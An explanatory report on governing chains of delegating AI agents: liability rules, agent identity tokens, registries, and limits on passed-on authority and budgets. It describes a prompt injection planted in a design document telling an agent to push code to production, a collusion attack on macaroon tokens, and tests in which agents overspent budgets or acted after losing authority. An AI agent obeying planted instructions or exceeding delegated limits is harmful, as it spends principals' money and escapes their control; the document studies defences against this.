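The original provider has to share information with the new provider. Hacker and Holweg report that negotiators removed the developers of general-purpose models from this duty, although those developers hold much of what the new provider needs, such as details of the training data. Hacker and Holweg think it is almost impossible for the new provider to comply, and they want the duty to cover model developers too.

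Article 25 covers tool suppliers in one paragraph, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, services and components about the information and technical access it needs. Most free and open-source tools are exempt. The agreement doesn't have to cover what authority the tool receives, and the provider can only make one with suppliers it knows. If an agent finds a payment tool in the middle of a task, its provider has no agreement with that tool's supplier. The provider of a purchasing agent doesn't need an agreement because purchasing isn't high-risk.

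Under **California's AB 316**, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves against a lawsuit over harm from it by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. The companies behind A, B and C would all lose the autonomy defense but could still blame one another.

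Courts may reject that excuse even without a statute. Hacker and Holweg describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline tried to present the chatbot as a separate agent. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable, though the case involved only one company and one chatbot.

### Which company should hold the duty

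**The model developer.** In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the large companies that build the most capable AI, rather than individual models or uses. They would identify these companies by features such as research spending. A developer's security and its approach to risk affect everything it builds, and a regulator can get to know a handful of companies well.

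This suits severe risks from AI development, including incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were OpenAI's own. It suits the purchase badly because the company that trained C's model doesn't know the buyer's limit or the supplier's name, and could learn them only by monitoring its customers' business.

**The provider of the coordinating agent.** Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that splits up a task, chooses sub-agents, passes information between them and decides when to pause for human approval. Whoever provides this software can add a safeguard once and have it apply to every customer. Xu and colleagues' experiments offer some support, since most of the restrictions their agents lost were lost when a supervisor first passed on the task.

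The AI Act also leaves gaps at this level. Hacker and Holweg point out that a company could build a powerful coordinating agent on models too small to fall under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act's high-risk list also omits some risky uses, such as having an agent write security updates and install them on laptops around the world.

They therefore consider an "Article 25 for agents". A company that turned a general-purpose model into a widely usable agent would become that agent's provider, with duties similar to a model developer's. They see "no major urgency" for such a reform. They think the strongest argument against it is that the core of the risk usually comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers. New duties would also burden the many small companies that build agents, and cybersecurity and liability laws already deal with part of the problem. Advocates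 of chain-based regulation can cite the paper for its focus on coordination, but not to claim that existing law has failed.

A chain may also have several coordinators. A chose B, but B chose C, and A's provider may have had no way of knowing.

UK regulators start with the deployer, the business that uses the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* earlier in 2026. It tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. In October, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal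 AI agents, which act for consumers.

These documents don't clearly establish a general rule that deployers answer for whole chains. The CMA's guidance protects a business's customers, so it wouldn't help the manufacturer recover money from B's company. When a consumer uses a personal agent, much of the responsibility falls on the company that supplies it. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) stressed that consumers must get clear information and fair terms.

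In a letter to ministers, the DRCF (2026) also set out what its member regulators expect from firms that bring personal agents to market. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, payments or investments. The UK seems to hold the business dealing with the consumer responsible, whether it built the agent or only uses it.

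In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain why the user of an AI system often can't manage its risks alone. Suppliers may keep a known risk confidential, or not realise that they have created one. Some risks arise from interactions between several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also give suppliers duties that reflect what they contributed, what they knew and what they could have prevented.

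**Each party answers for its own handover.** *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, would make every handover a new obligation that both agents sign. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A would answer for choosing B and for the terms it set, and B would answer for choosing C. The linked signatures would help show where a restriction was lost, and each agent's track record would reflect its choice of sub-agents as well as its own work.

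*Delegation Rights* (2026) instead divides responsibility by who can best prevent each problem. The agent's provider answers for actions outside the permitted scope, the account holder answers for fraudulent instructions, and the platform where the agent acts answers for negligence in basic security.

Both proposals put the duty on someone who can reduce the risk, so they are a good basis for preventive rules. A's provider, for example, can limit B to the access it needs without involving anyone else. The proposals work less well for compensation. The manufacturer would have to find out which handover went wrong before it knew whom to claim against, and sometimes no single handover went wrong, as when three individually acceptable payments add up to too much.

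*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) finds a precedent for this in corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of working out each employee's share. The comparison is weak for A, B and C because their companies have no common owner or bank account, and the agents may have worked together for only a few seconds.

### Who pays if C sends €10,000 to a fraudster

Suppose B finds a fake supplier offering the parts for exactly €10,000. C pays, the parts never arrive and the thieves empty the account, even though no agent has exceeded the buyer's limit.

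Hacker and Holweg propose contract rules under which an agent's order would normally bind the company that deploys the agent, unless the other side acts in bad faith. The manufacturer would therefore owe the thieves nothing, although they already have the money.

The EU's revised product liability law doesn't help a company that has lost a payment either, because it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the law makes producers strictly liable for defective software, even if the defect comes from what the software learned after its release, and that member states have to put it into national law by December 2026.

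Under **deployer liability**, the manufacturer bears the whole loss. It may have a contractual claim against A's provider, but software contracts often cap such claims. The rule is simple, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to choose A carefully and set a sensible limit.

The main objection is that the manufacturer had little control over what went wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that a deployer probably controls an agent, in the legal sense, if the deployer can configure, constrain and shut down the agent. The manufacturer can do all of this to A, but none of it to B, which chose the fake supplier, or to C, which the manufacturer has never heard of. Its only real protection would have been to forbid A to delegate.

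The rule is harsher on the manufacturer if its agent exceeds its limit with an honest supplier. If the agent had a €10,000 limit and placed a €40,000 order, Hacker and Holweg would make the order binding on the manufacturer unless the supplier knew, or should have known, about the limit. Their remedy is a "traffic light", a standard signal that shows people and machines how much authority an agent has. A supplier that ignored the signal could not hold the manufacturer to the order.

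Under joint liability, the manufacturer could demand the full €10,000 from the company behind A, B or C, and the three companies would then divide the loss. Suppose a court assigns 70% of the blame to B's company for not checking the supplier, 20% to A's for choosing B, and 10% to C's for paying into a new account without a warning. If all three can pay, they owe €7,000, €2,000 and €1,000 respectively. If B's company is bankrupt and nobody can find A's, C's company has to pay the full €10,000 even though it was only 10% to blame.

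The victim is much more likely to get its money back, but the richest company ends up insuring a chain it didn't design. Payment companies might respond by charging more for requests from unfamiliar agents or refusing them, which would favour large, established providers. Dividing the loss fairly also depends on the records each company kept.

Tomašev and colleagues propose **liability firebreaks**, points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Suppose there is a firebreak where B hands the payment to C. If B accepts liability, B's company owes the manufacturer €10,000 and can't avoid paying by blaming C. If B stops, the request for authority goes back through A to the buyer, who can look at the supplier before any money moves. If she approves the payment, the manufacturer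 presumably bears the loss.

An AI agent can't owe money, so B's company has to decide in advance which liabilities B may accept. Suppose one in 1,000 payments of this size goes to a thief. Accepting liability then costs the company an average of €10 per payment, which it could add to its fee. If the rate among new suppliers is one in 50, the average cost rises to €200, and interrupting the buyer for a few minutes is probably cheaper. In theory, agents would ask the buyer mainly when the risk was high, and no regulator would have to define "high" for every kind of purchase.

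The main objection is that accepting liability means little if the company can't pay. A small provider could take on liability for thousands of payments and collapse after the first large fraud. Customers of the UK's appointed representatives have already had to turn to a compensation scheme when the responsible firms couldn't pay. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to take out insurance or post a bond. That would help, but the cost would again be hardest on small companies.

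One weakness of asking the principal is that people may begin to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions, as Reed and colleagues warn. If the manufacturer's agents place 300 orders a month and each order prompts two questions, the buyer has 600 requests to approve and will probably stop reading them. The firebreak then has the same effect as deployer liability, but with extra approval steps. Tomašev and colleagues would make firebreaks stricter for tasks that can't be undone, which should limit the number of questions if B can search freely and has to stop only before a payment.

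For payments, a firebreak with compulsory insurance looks like the best of these options, because the possible loss is known in advance and an insurer can price it. It is less suitable for hiring, because nobody can say beforehand how large the loss from an unfair rejection will be, and the rejected applicant never agreed to the arrangements between the companies. She knows only the manufacturer, so the manufacturer should answer to her first and then recover what it can from the companies behind A, B and C.

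## Identifying each agent and the person behind it

The manufacturer can recover money from the companies behind A, B and C only if it can find them. An agent card isn't enough, because even a valid signature on it identifies only a web domain. Anyone tracing the payment needs to know which running agent sent each request, who that agent's operator was, and which principal the agent was acting for. The operator is the company that runs the agent and can switch it off.

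Nobody can answer these questions from the model's name alone. Suppose C's operator starts a new copy of C for each of the 5,000 payments it handles a day. The copies act for unrelated principals but all run on the same model, and B may run on it too, so knowing the model wouldn't show who authorised the €9,400 payment.

It is less obvious how long an agent's identity should last. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for one task. A temporary identifier is enough to trace a payment if the operator can still match it to a principal months later.

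### Three linked tokens

The design by South and colleagues builds on two standards behind everyday web logins. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, for example so that an online calendar can read her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who she is. A login service, called an OpenID provider, checks her login and signs a token that other services accept. In the purchase, the design would work as follows:

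1. The buyer logs in, and the OpenID provider issues a user ID token, just as it would for any other login.
2. She registers A with the provider. A then has an agent ID token, which may contain only a unique identifier or may also describe A's abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems. A vendor could do this in the background whenever a customer creates an agent.
3. She signs a delegation token that authorises A to act for her. It can set out what A may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each, which is a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the token.
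4. A presents the tokens to the supplier's ordering system, which checks the signatures, the references and the permission before it accepts the order.

Without the delegation token, the supplier would know that the buyer and A both exist, but not that she had authorised A. Linking her to A also makes it harder for a thief to use her permission with a different agent, as long as the supplier checks that the agent presenting the token holds A's secret key. Many systems skip that check. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, which is why the thieves in the Drift case could use the tokens they stole.

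The OpenID provider confirms only that somebody logged in to the buyer's account. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, but a free email address proves very little. A staff account would suit the purchase best, because the principal is the manufacturer and the supplier needs to know that the buyer works there. The supplier would still have to trust the manufacturer's records of who may spend its money.

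None of the tokens proves that A will behave well, but a description of A's limitations could prevent some mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for human review. The portal would still rely on whoever wrote the description, unless an outside auditor or regulator had signed it.

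The three tokens cover the handover from the buyer to A. The buyer can't sign a delegation token for B if she doesn't know B exists, so B needs its own identity and some proof that A passed on part of her permission. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification intended to carry permission along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step.

### Identifiers without a central issuer, and card networks

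A decentralised identifier (DID) removes the need to trust an OpenID provider. The agent's software creates a secret key and a matching public key, and derives the identifier from the public key. Anyone can look up the identifier, find the public key and check that a message came from whoever holds the secret key. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that DIDs suit agents better than centrally issued identifiers such as email addresses, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that share no registrar.

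The drawback is that anyone can create thousands of DIDs at almost no cost. A DID proves that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is. To establish that, somebody the supplier trusts has to sign a statement about the holder, known as a verifiable credential. For example, a chamber of commerce might certify that a key belongs to B's company. The supplier then has to trust the chamber instead of a login provider.

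Ramil and colleagues also worry that an operator could build a good reputation under one identifier and then secretly switch the agent to a malicious model. They would add a fingerprint of the model and check whether the agent's behaviour still matches it. This might catch some switches, but operators also change models for legitimate reasons. A company that rents a model over the internet also usually lacks the files needed to fingerprint it. In a chain-based regime, it may be enough that the operator stays responsible whichever model it uses.

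Card networks vouch for shopping agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that a shop can distinguish them from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents a token to use in place of the customer's card number. The banks that issued the cards already know their customers, so they can identify the person behind an agent if something goes wrong. But C pays by bank transfer, so neither scheme would identify it. Neither was built for tasks such as ranking job applicants.

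| Identifier | What it proves | What it leaves open | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Which model the operator claims to use | Which agent, operator and principal are involved | The operator |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | An account holder gave this agent this permission | Whether she may act for her company, and which agents join later | The login provider for the account, the user for the permission |
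| Decentralised identifier | The same key holder sent both messages | Who that is | Nobody, unless someone signs a credential |
| Card-network scheme | The network has accepted the agent | What the agent does apart from paying by card | The card network |

### Standards and uptake in late 2026

Many agents log in with their users' passwords, so they don't identify themselves at all. NIST calls this common but gives no figures. Such an agent looks like its user to the service, so the supplier's records would show that the buyer had placed the order herself. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

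Companies can do much of this for their own agents with existing standards. It is harder with consumers' agents, because a shop has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves. The standards body FIDO is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users' identities, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

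NIST's project is moving slowly. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but that in November NIST was still planning the project to demonstrate the standards in practice. The NCCoE summarizes the responses and invites further comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) In October, NIST published design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

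The first stage of the project covers agents inside an organisation. Booth and colleagues exclude "external agents from untrusted sources", and the manufacturer would probably have to treat B and C as such agents. A government that wanted to require identification between companies today could therefore use several technical standards from NIST's list, but it would have no tested NIST guide to using them between organisations that don't know each other.

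The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, similarly describes the underlying identity systems as "still maturing" in its response to NIST. A group at the foundation had published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that US federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents.

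### Senator Warner's bill

On 29 June 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051 and that it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm's summary of the introduced bill describes the same main parts as the June draft.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would let people use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, which the draft defines as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. In return, anyone who operates or offers such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface for agents. Warner's office calls this a registry "for trusted AI agents" in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive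 AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), but under the draft the provider registers, so a company running ten million copies of an agent would register once.

The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration, so a dishonest provider could apparently operate for months before anyone checked. The FTC could later remove providers that broke the rules, and platforms could turn away agents whose providers hadn't registered.

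The draft would also require an agent to get the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization" before passing the user's authority to another company's agent, which would have the same duties as the first. If the buyer used A on a large marketplace, A would need her permission to bring in B. However, the duty to register depends on using a platform's interface, so if B only searched for suppliers elsewhere, its operator probably wouldn't have to register, and the FTC's list would not include everyone in the chain.

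A larger gap, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, is that the bill expects agents to enter a platform through their own interface and doesn't cover agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. An agent with a borrowed password could therefore avoid the system that careful providers would register with. The bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its permission.

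Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the necessary technology exists. NIST would have 180 days to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity, its registration and its user's permission. That deadline looks optimistic, given how long NIST has spent on the concept paper. Goodman also thinks the registration requirement may depend on the FTC being more independent than it is, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies. Removal from the register could shut a provider out of every large platform, so the grounds for removal and the right to appeal would matter a great deal.

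### Deciding what to register

Any chain-based regime needs some kind of registry. A valid signature on C's payment request identifies only a public key, and that key can be traced to a company only if someone reliable has recorded whose it is. Financial regulators could rely on their existing lists of licensed firms, but lawmakers have to decide what a registry for AI agents should list.

Listing every running agent would be pointless, because nearly all the entries would be for agents that had already stopped running. If the manufacturer placed 300 orders a month and used three new agents for each, it would add 900 entries a month. Listing agents as products, as the EU database does with high-risk systems, is manageable and helps with recalls, but it doesn't show who was running a particular copy. Listing principals would put everyone who uses an agent on a government register.

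Listing operators looks best because there are far fewer of them than there are running agents, they usually last for years, and a court can order them to pay. Each entry could contain just the operator's legal name, address, a contact person and the public keys it uses to sign for its agents. The operator would keep its own list of which agent acted for which principal and give officials the relevant names when the law required it. NIST reports that many technology vendors are already building registries of agents, so software for these private lists is in development.

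The EU's trading rules treat clients of clients similarly. The registry would fail if operators kept poor lists or registered under false names, so somebody would have to check the entries. A law could keep the registry small by requiring registration only from companies whose agents accept authority from other companies' agents to spend money or take irreversible actions. The law would still have to deal separately with agents whose owners can't be found.

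### Privacy and anonymity

Warner's draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. She would have to register with a federal agency before her agent could shop for her through a large platform's agent interface, although she could shop there by hand without registering. Exempting such people would solve this, but fraudsters would claim the exemption too. It might be better to let the platform vouch for her agent, since the platform already has her account and can suspend it.

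If every service checks A's tokens with the same login provider, that provider can track which services A uses and what its principal is interested in. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as a partial solution, because the holder can reveal some facts and withhold others. While A compared prices, a supplier could learn that A was acting for a real company with €10,000 to spend, without learning the company's name. They also propose separate credentials for a person's work and private life, so that a service can refuse to let an assistant mix the two.

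Verifiable credentials offer this privacy, but they would need extra work to match existing login systems' well-tested ways of renewing and withdrawing tokens on a large scale. South and colleagues therefore expect a combination of the two to be the most practical. Permanent identifiers also create a problem, because services can compare their records and track an agent across them. Using a different identifier for each service prevents this but also lets a badly behaved agent start again with a clean record. A registry of operators reduces this problem, since the agent's identifier can change while the company responsible for it stays the same.

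Some people have stronger reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee whose agent is looking for a lawyer to sue her employer. If only the operator knows her name, the websites her agent visits can't learn it from the agent's credentials, but a court order or a data breach could still expose it. A chain-based regime can't remove this risk entirely, because it depends on somebody being able to find the principal.

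The best protection is to require identification less often. South and colleagues note that an agent needs no special authorisation for a simple web search. A law could likewise require no more of an agent than a service would require of a person doing the same thing. An agent would then need no identification to read a public page, a login where people normally log in, and a verified identity where a bank would require one.

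Website operators may object that they can cope with one anonymous visitor but not with 10,000 anonymous agents. South and colleagues discuss "personhood credentials", which can show that a real person is behind an agent without revealing who that person is. A website could use these to limit each person to a few agents. They would do little to help a manufacturer trying to recover €10,000, because they are designed to hide the person's name.

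## Limiting and withdrawing the authority that is passed on

With a registry of operators, the manufacturer could find the company behind C after an overpayment. Preventing the overpayment requires limits on the authority each agent receives and a way to withdraw it.

*Overlaying Governance*, by two researchers at Huawei, limits delegated authority by letting an agent open a file only if somebody with access has authorised the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent is working in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. Software stores these relationships as a graph and looks for a complete path each time an agent makes a request.

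In the paper's software development example, a planning agent asks a second agent to read a design document, which contains a planted instruction to push the team's code to production. The second agent may try to follow the instruction, but its request to push the code fails because no path connects it to the code. This protection depends on every request going through the check and on one central system that all the agents can reach.

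Common products do less to limit the authority that is passed on. Surapani and colleagues compared documented set-ups with seven requirements, one of which is attenuation. When one agent calls another in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, it uses a role's permissions rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated. For agents in different companies, they found no documented set-up, so they constructed one.

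### The subset rule

Let *S*ᵢ be the set of all the actions that the agent at step *i* of a chain may take, with each action described in full: what it is, which account it uses, how much it costs and when it happens. Attenuation then means that, at every handover,

*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ

The buyer allowed A to pay up to €10,000, so the actions she authorized include paying a supplier €9,400 on Thursday. Paying €12,000 is over the limit, so neither A nor any agent further down the chain may do it.

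*Bounded Agents* (2026) guarantees this by limiting each agent to actions that both the previous agent's permissions and its own role allow. If C's role allows payments of up to €50,000 from any account, and C receives permission for €10,000 from the parts account, then C may pay up to €10,000 from the parts account. This overlap can't be larger than either set of permissions, so the subset rule always holds. The software around the agents calculates the overlap, which means no agent sets its own limits.

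Strict attenuation would have blocked the original purchase, because B had no permission to pay and so none to pass on to C. The safest fix is for A to authorise C directly once B has found a supplier, which would also ensure that A knows C exists.

Amounts are easy to compare, but other permissions may not be. For example, "order the parts" may or may not include "arrange delivery". *Overlaying Governance* leaves such questions to the people who write the rules in each field. The problem is worse between companies because each may name permissions differently. Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving service then can't confirm that the scope has narrowed.

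A scope can combine several kinds of limit, and each requires the service that checks it to know something different.

| Limit | In the purchase | What the service must know |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay, but don't change a supplier's bank details | Which operation the agent is requesting |
| Resource | Only the parts account | Which account the money comes from |
| Amount | €10,000 in total | Everything the agents have already spent |
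| Time | Until Friday at 17:00 | The correct time |
| Condition | Only suppliers on the approved list | The current list |
| Chain length | C may not delegate the payment | How many handovers have taken place |
| Several approvals | Two managers for anything above €5,000 | Whether both have signed |

*Overlaying Governance* describes versions of most of these controls, but its core model leaves joint approvals and limits on chain length to add-ons. *Bounded Agents* adds ceilings on the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data and the total damage a chain could do. Damage is much harder to measure than spending, so the damage ceiling would be only as reliable as the estimates behind it.

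### How a credential carries a limit

The established method is token exchange, which the internet's main standards body published in 2020 as RFC 8693. A sends its token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one for C that covers a single payment. The server decides whether to issue it. Companies can add this to their existing login systems, but the server has to be available at each handover. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) notes that every company also needs its own server, and that companies must set up an arrangement before they can verify each other's tokens. It also says that the new token has no record of the original chain. That seems too harsh, because the standard includes a field for naming the agents involved, although servers don't have to fill it in.

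The alternative is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with a function called HMAC. It turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key or work backwards from. The issuer holds a secret key *k* and creates the first code. Each new limit then produces the next one:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token's name)

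*t*ⱼ₊₁ = HMAC(*t*ⱼ, next limit)

To restrict C to €5,000, A uses its current code as the key, calculates a new code from the text of the limit, and gives C only the new code and the list of limits. C can add more limits in the same way but can't remove A's, because that would require the earlier code, which C never had. The payment service holds *k*, so it can repeat the whole calculation and reject the token if the final codes don't match.

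Macaroons have two weaknesses. Prakash points out that any service that can check a macaroon can also forge one, because checking requires the secret key. Agents don't hold the key, so they can't check the macaroons they pass on. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes how two dishonest agents on either side of an honest one could exploit this second weakness. The first dishonest agent misstates which limits the issuer set, and the honest agent then adds a limit it would not otherwise have approved. The attack needs a very particular arrangement of agents.

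A newer format called Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone can check a token but only the right key holder can sign each part. Prakash's protocol builds on Biscuit. Each agent adds a signed block that names the next agent, its scope and the purpose of the handover. A token fails the check if any block would widen the scope.

Adoption is the main obstacle. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that no major identity provider supported macaroons or Biscuit natively in March 2026. Kolhe works for Okta, one of those providers, so the admission is credible, though his article also promotes the kind of product Okta sells.

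Mandates for agent payments attach the limits to one purchase. In the Agent Payments Protocol, as Google announced it in September 2025, a buyer who won't be present for the final order signs an intent mandate stating what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. The bank or card network then receives a payment mandate showing that an agent took part. If the manufacturer's buyer signed a cart mandate for 8 mm bolts, a supplier who delivered 6 mm bolts could not claim she had agreed to them.

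### How two obedient agents can spend €20,000

Suppose A splits the order between two payment agents, C and D, and gives each of them A's full €10,000 limit. Both handovers follow the subset rule, because each agent's scope is a subset of A's. But if each agent pays €10,000, the manufacturer spends €20,000, twice A's limit.

The rule compares permissions, and a permission doesn't shrink when an agent uses it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that Prakash's tokens have the same limitation. Each token's budget sets a ceiling for that token but doesn't keep a running total. Zhu and Wang cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in real systems.

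One solution is to divide the money. If A has a budget *B*, spends *c* itself and gives its sub-agents budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the rule becomes

*c* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a whole delegation chain stays within its first budget if each agent's own spending, plus the budgets it gives out, fits within the budget it received. An agent at the end of the chain gives out no budgets and spends no more than it received. Its parent and everything below that parent therefore stay within the parent's budget, and the same argument applies at each level up to the top.

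Dividing the money makes it less flexible. Suppose C gets €6,000 and D gets €4,000, but C's parts cost €4,400 and D's cost €5,000. The total of €9,400 is within the buyer's limit, but D can't pay for its parts even though C has €1,600 left over.

The other solution is a central account. C and D request money from it before each payment, and it declines requests once the total reaches €10,000. This avoids leaving money with an agent that doesn't need it, but every payment has to wait for approval, and none can go ahead while the account is unavailable. Agents from different companies also have to agree on who runs it. For payments, the simplest option may be an ordinary bank account with €10,000 in it and no overdraft.

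Better software can't remove this trade-off. Zhu and Wang prove this using two agents, C and D, that have lost contact and have only enough money left between them for one payment. If each must be able to approve a request on its own, C will approve one because it has no record of D receiving any. D will do the same, and together they will overspend. To prevent this, either somebody must divide the money beforehand or at least one agent must wait.

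Giving each agent part of the budget and keeping the rest in a central account reduces how often agents must contact that account. C and D could start with €3,000 each while the account keeps €4,000. C would then need €1,400 more and D €2,000 more, so each would contact the account once. Payments covered by the initial €3,000 would need no contact.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested whether it is enough to tell agents how much of their allowance they have left. A team of three agents, one to plan, one to carry out commands and one to check the work, could run 20 commands in total. Heng used the same OpenAI model throughout and ran each arrangement five times.

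| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 attempted |
| Team sees the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Central counter refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 in every run |
| Fixed shares of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | No more than 20 |

The central counter didn't lead to worse work. Teams with it averaged 0.874 on the task, compared with 0.860 without enforcement. Teams with fixed shares scored 0.960, but Heng also removed another check from those runs, so the result doesn't show that dividing a budget is better. Five runs of one task is a small test. The failure of the live count still matters, because a warning on a screen is the easiest control to add and probably the one companies would try first.

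Totals other than money are harder to limit. What an agent learns, for example, has no obvious unit to count. An agent that may read applicants' addresses, graduation dates and social media pages could work out something that no single source reveals, such as who is likely to be pregnant. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of controls and found that, at best, they partly limited what agents could learn by combining permitted information.

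### Taking permission back

The buyer may want to stop A because she has changed her mind or suspects that something has gone wrong. A short-lived credential expires on its own. The issuer can also publish a revocation list of the credentials it has cancelled, which services check before they accept a credential.

Suppose C starts making a mistaken €200 payment every minute, and the buyer withdraws permission at once. If C's token lasts five minutes and the server refuses to renew it, C can waste up to €1,000 more. If the token lasts a day and the bank updates its copy of the revocation list every hour, C could otherwise make up to €12,000 of payments before the next update, but the €10,000 limit would stop it first.

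Short token lifetimes work even if the bank is never told about the withdrawal, so they are useful between companies that don't share a list of withdrawn tokens. But an agent working for eight hours would have to renew a five-minute token 96 times, and a failure at the server that renews tokens would stop every agent that depends on it. A service can also check each token with the issuer when it is used. This is the fastest way to withdraw permission, but it makes every payment depend on the issuer being available.

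Whether stopping A also stops C depends on how C got its permission. After a token exchange, C holds a separate token that may keep working until it expires, unless the server has recorded that it came from A's token. With a chained token, a service can reject everything that contains A's block, provided it has been notified of the withdrawal. In *Overlaying Governance*, removing the link between the buyer and A breaks every path that runs through A. C loses access at its next check unless another authorised person has also delegated to it. That exception is reasonable, but a buyer who wants to stop C completely would also have to find the second path.

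Surapani and colleagues consider withdrawing authority from sub-agents an unsolved problem in general, especially when the sub-agents have stored data or already have requests waiting. Stopping everything at once can also cause harm. If C loses its permission after A has placed the order, the manufacturer may owe a supplier money that no agent can pay. Somebody therefore has to receive a list of unfinished work.

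Heng's tests show the value of checking again just before an agent acts. In seven tasks set in a simulated phone company, something changed partway through that made a planned action invalid, for example because the agent no longer had the authority for it. Without a check, agents went ahead in 14 of 34 runs. An ordinary check of the current rules stopped them in all 35 runs, and it blocked no correct actions in the tasks where nothing had changed. However, the check did not stop agents from acting on an outdated figure that none of the rules covered, which they did in all 10 such runs.

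Withdrawing an agent's permission doesn't undo a payment it has already made. Bucci and Lu note that someone may withdraw permission while an agent is using it, and that no design prevents this. They want rules set in advance for whether such an action may finish and how to record the outcome.

A lost reply causes a less obvious problem. Suppose C and D each have €5,000 of a €10,000 budget. D spends its share. C sends a €5,000 payment but gets no answer, so A assumes the payment failed and gives the money to D, which spends that too. Then C's payment goes through, and the agents have spent €15,000.

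Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating C's €5,000 as spent until the payment service proves that it didn't make the payment and no longer can. Silence doesn't count as proof, however long it lasts. The money that is available, on its way to another agent, reserved, uncertain, spent or written off must always add up to the original budget. Their prototype stayed within the budget in tests with crashes, lost connections and duplicate messages, but they haven't tried it in a real business. Under this method, money can stay frozen if the proof never arrives.

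### Delays, blocked attacks and refused work

Most of the measured delays from such checks are small, although speed is a common worry. *Overlaying Governance* used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. In the largest Drive test, the framework raised the median time for a check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average more than doubled because a few checks were slow. The tests measured only speed and memory, not how many violations the framework would prevent.

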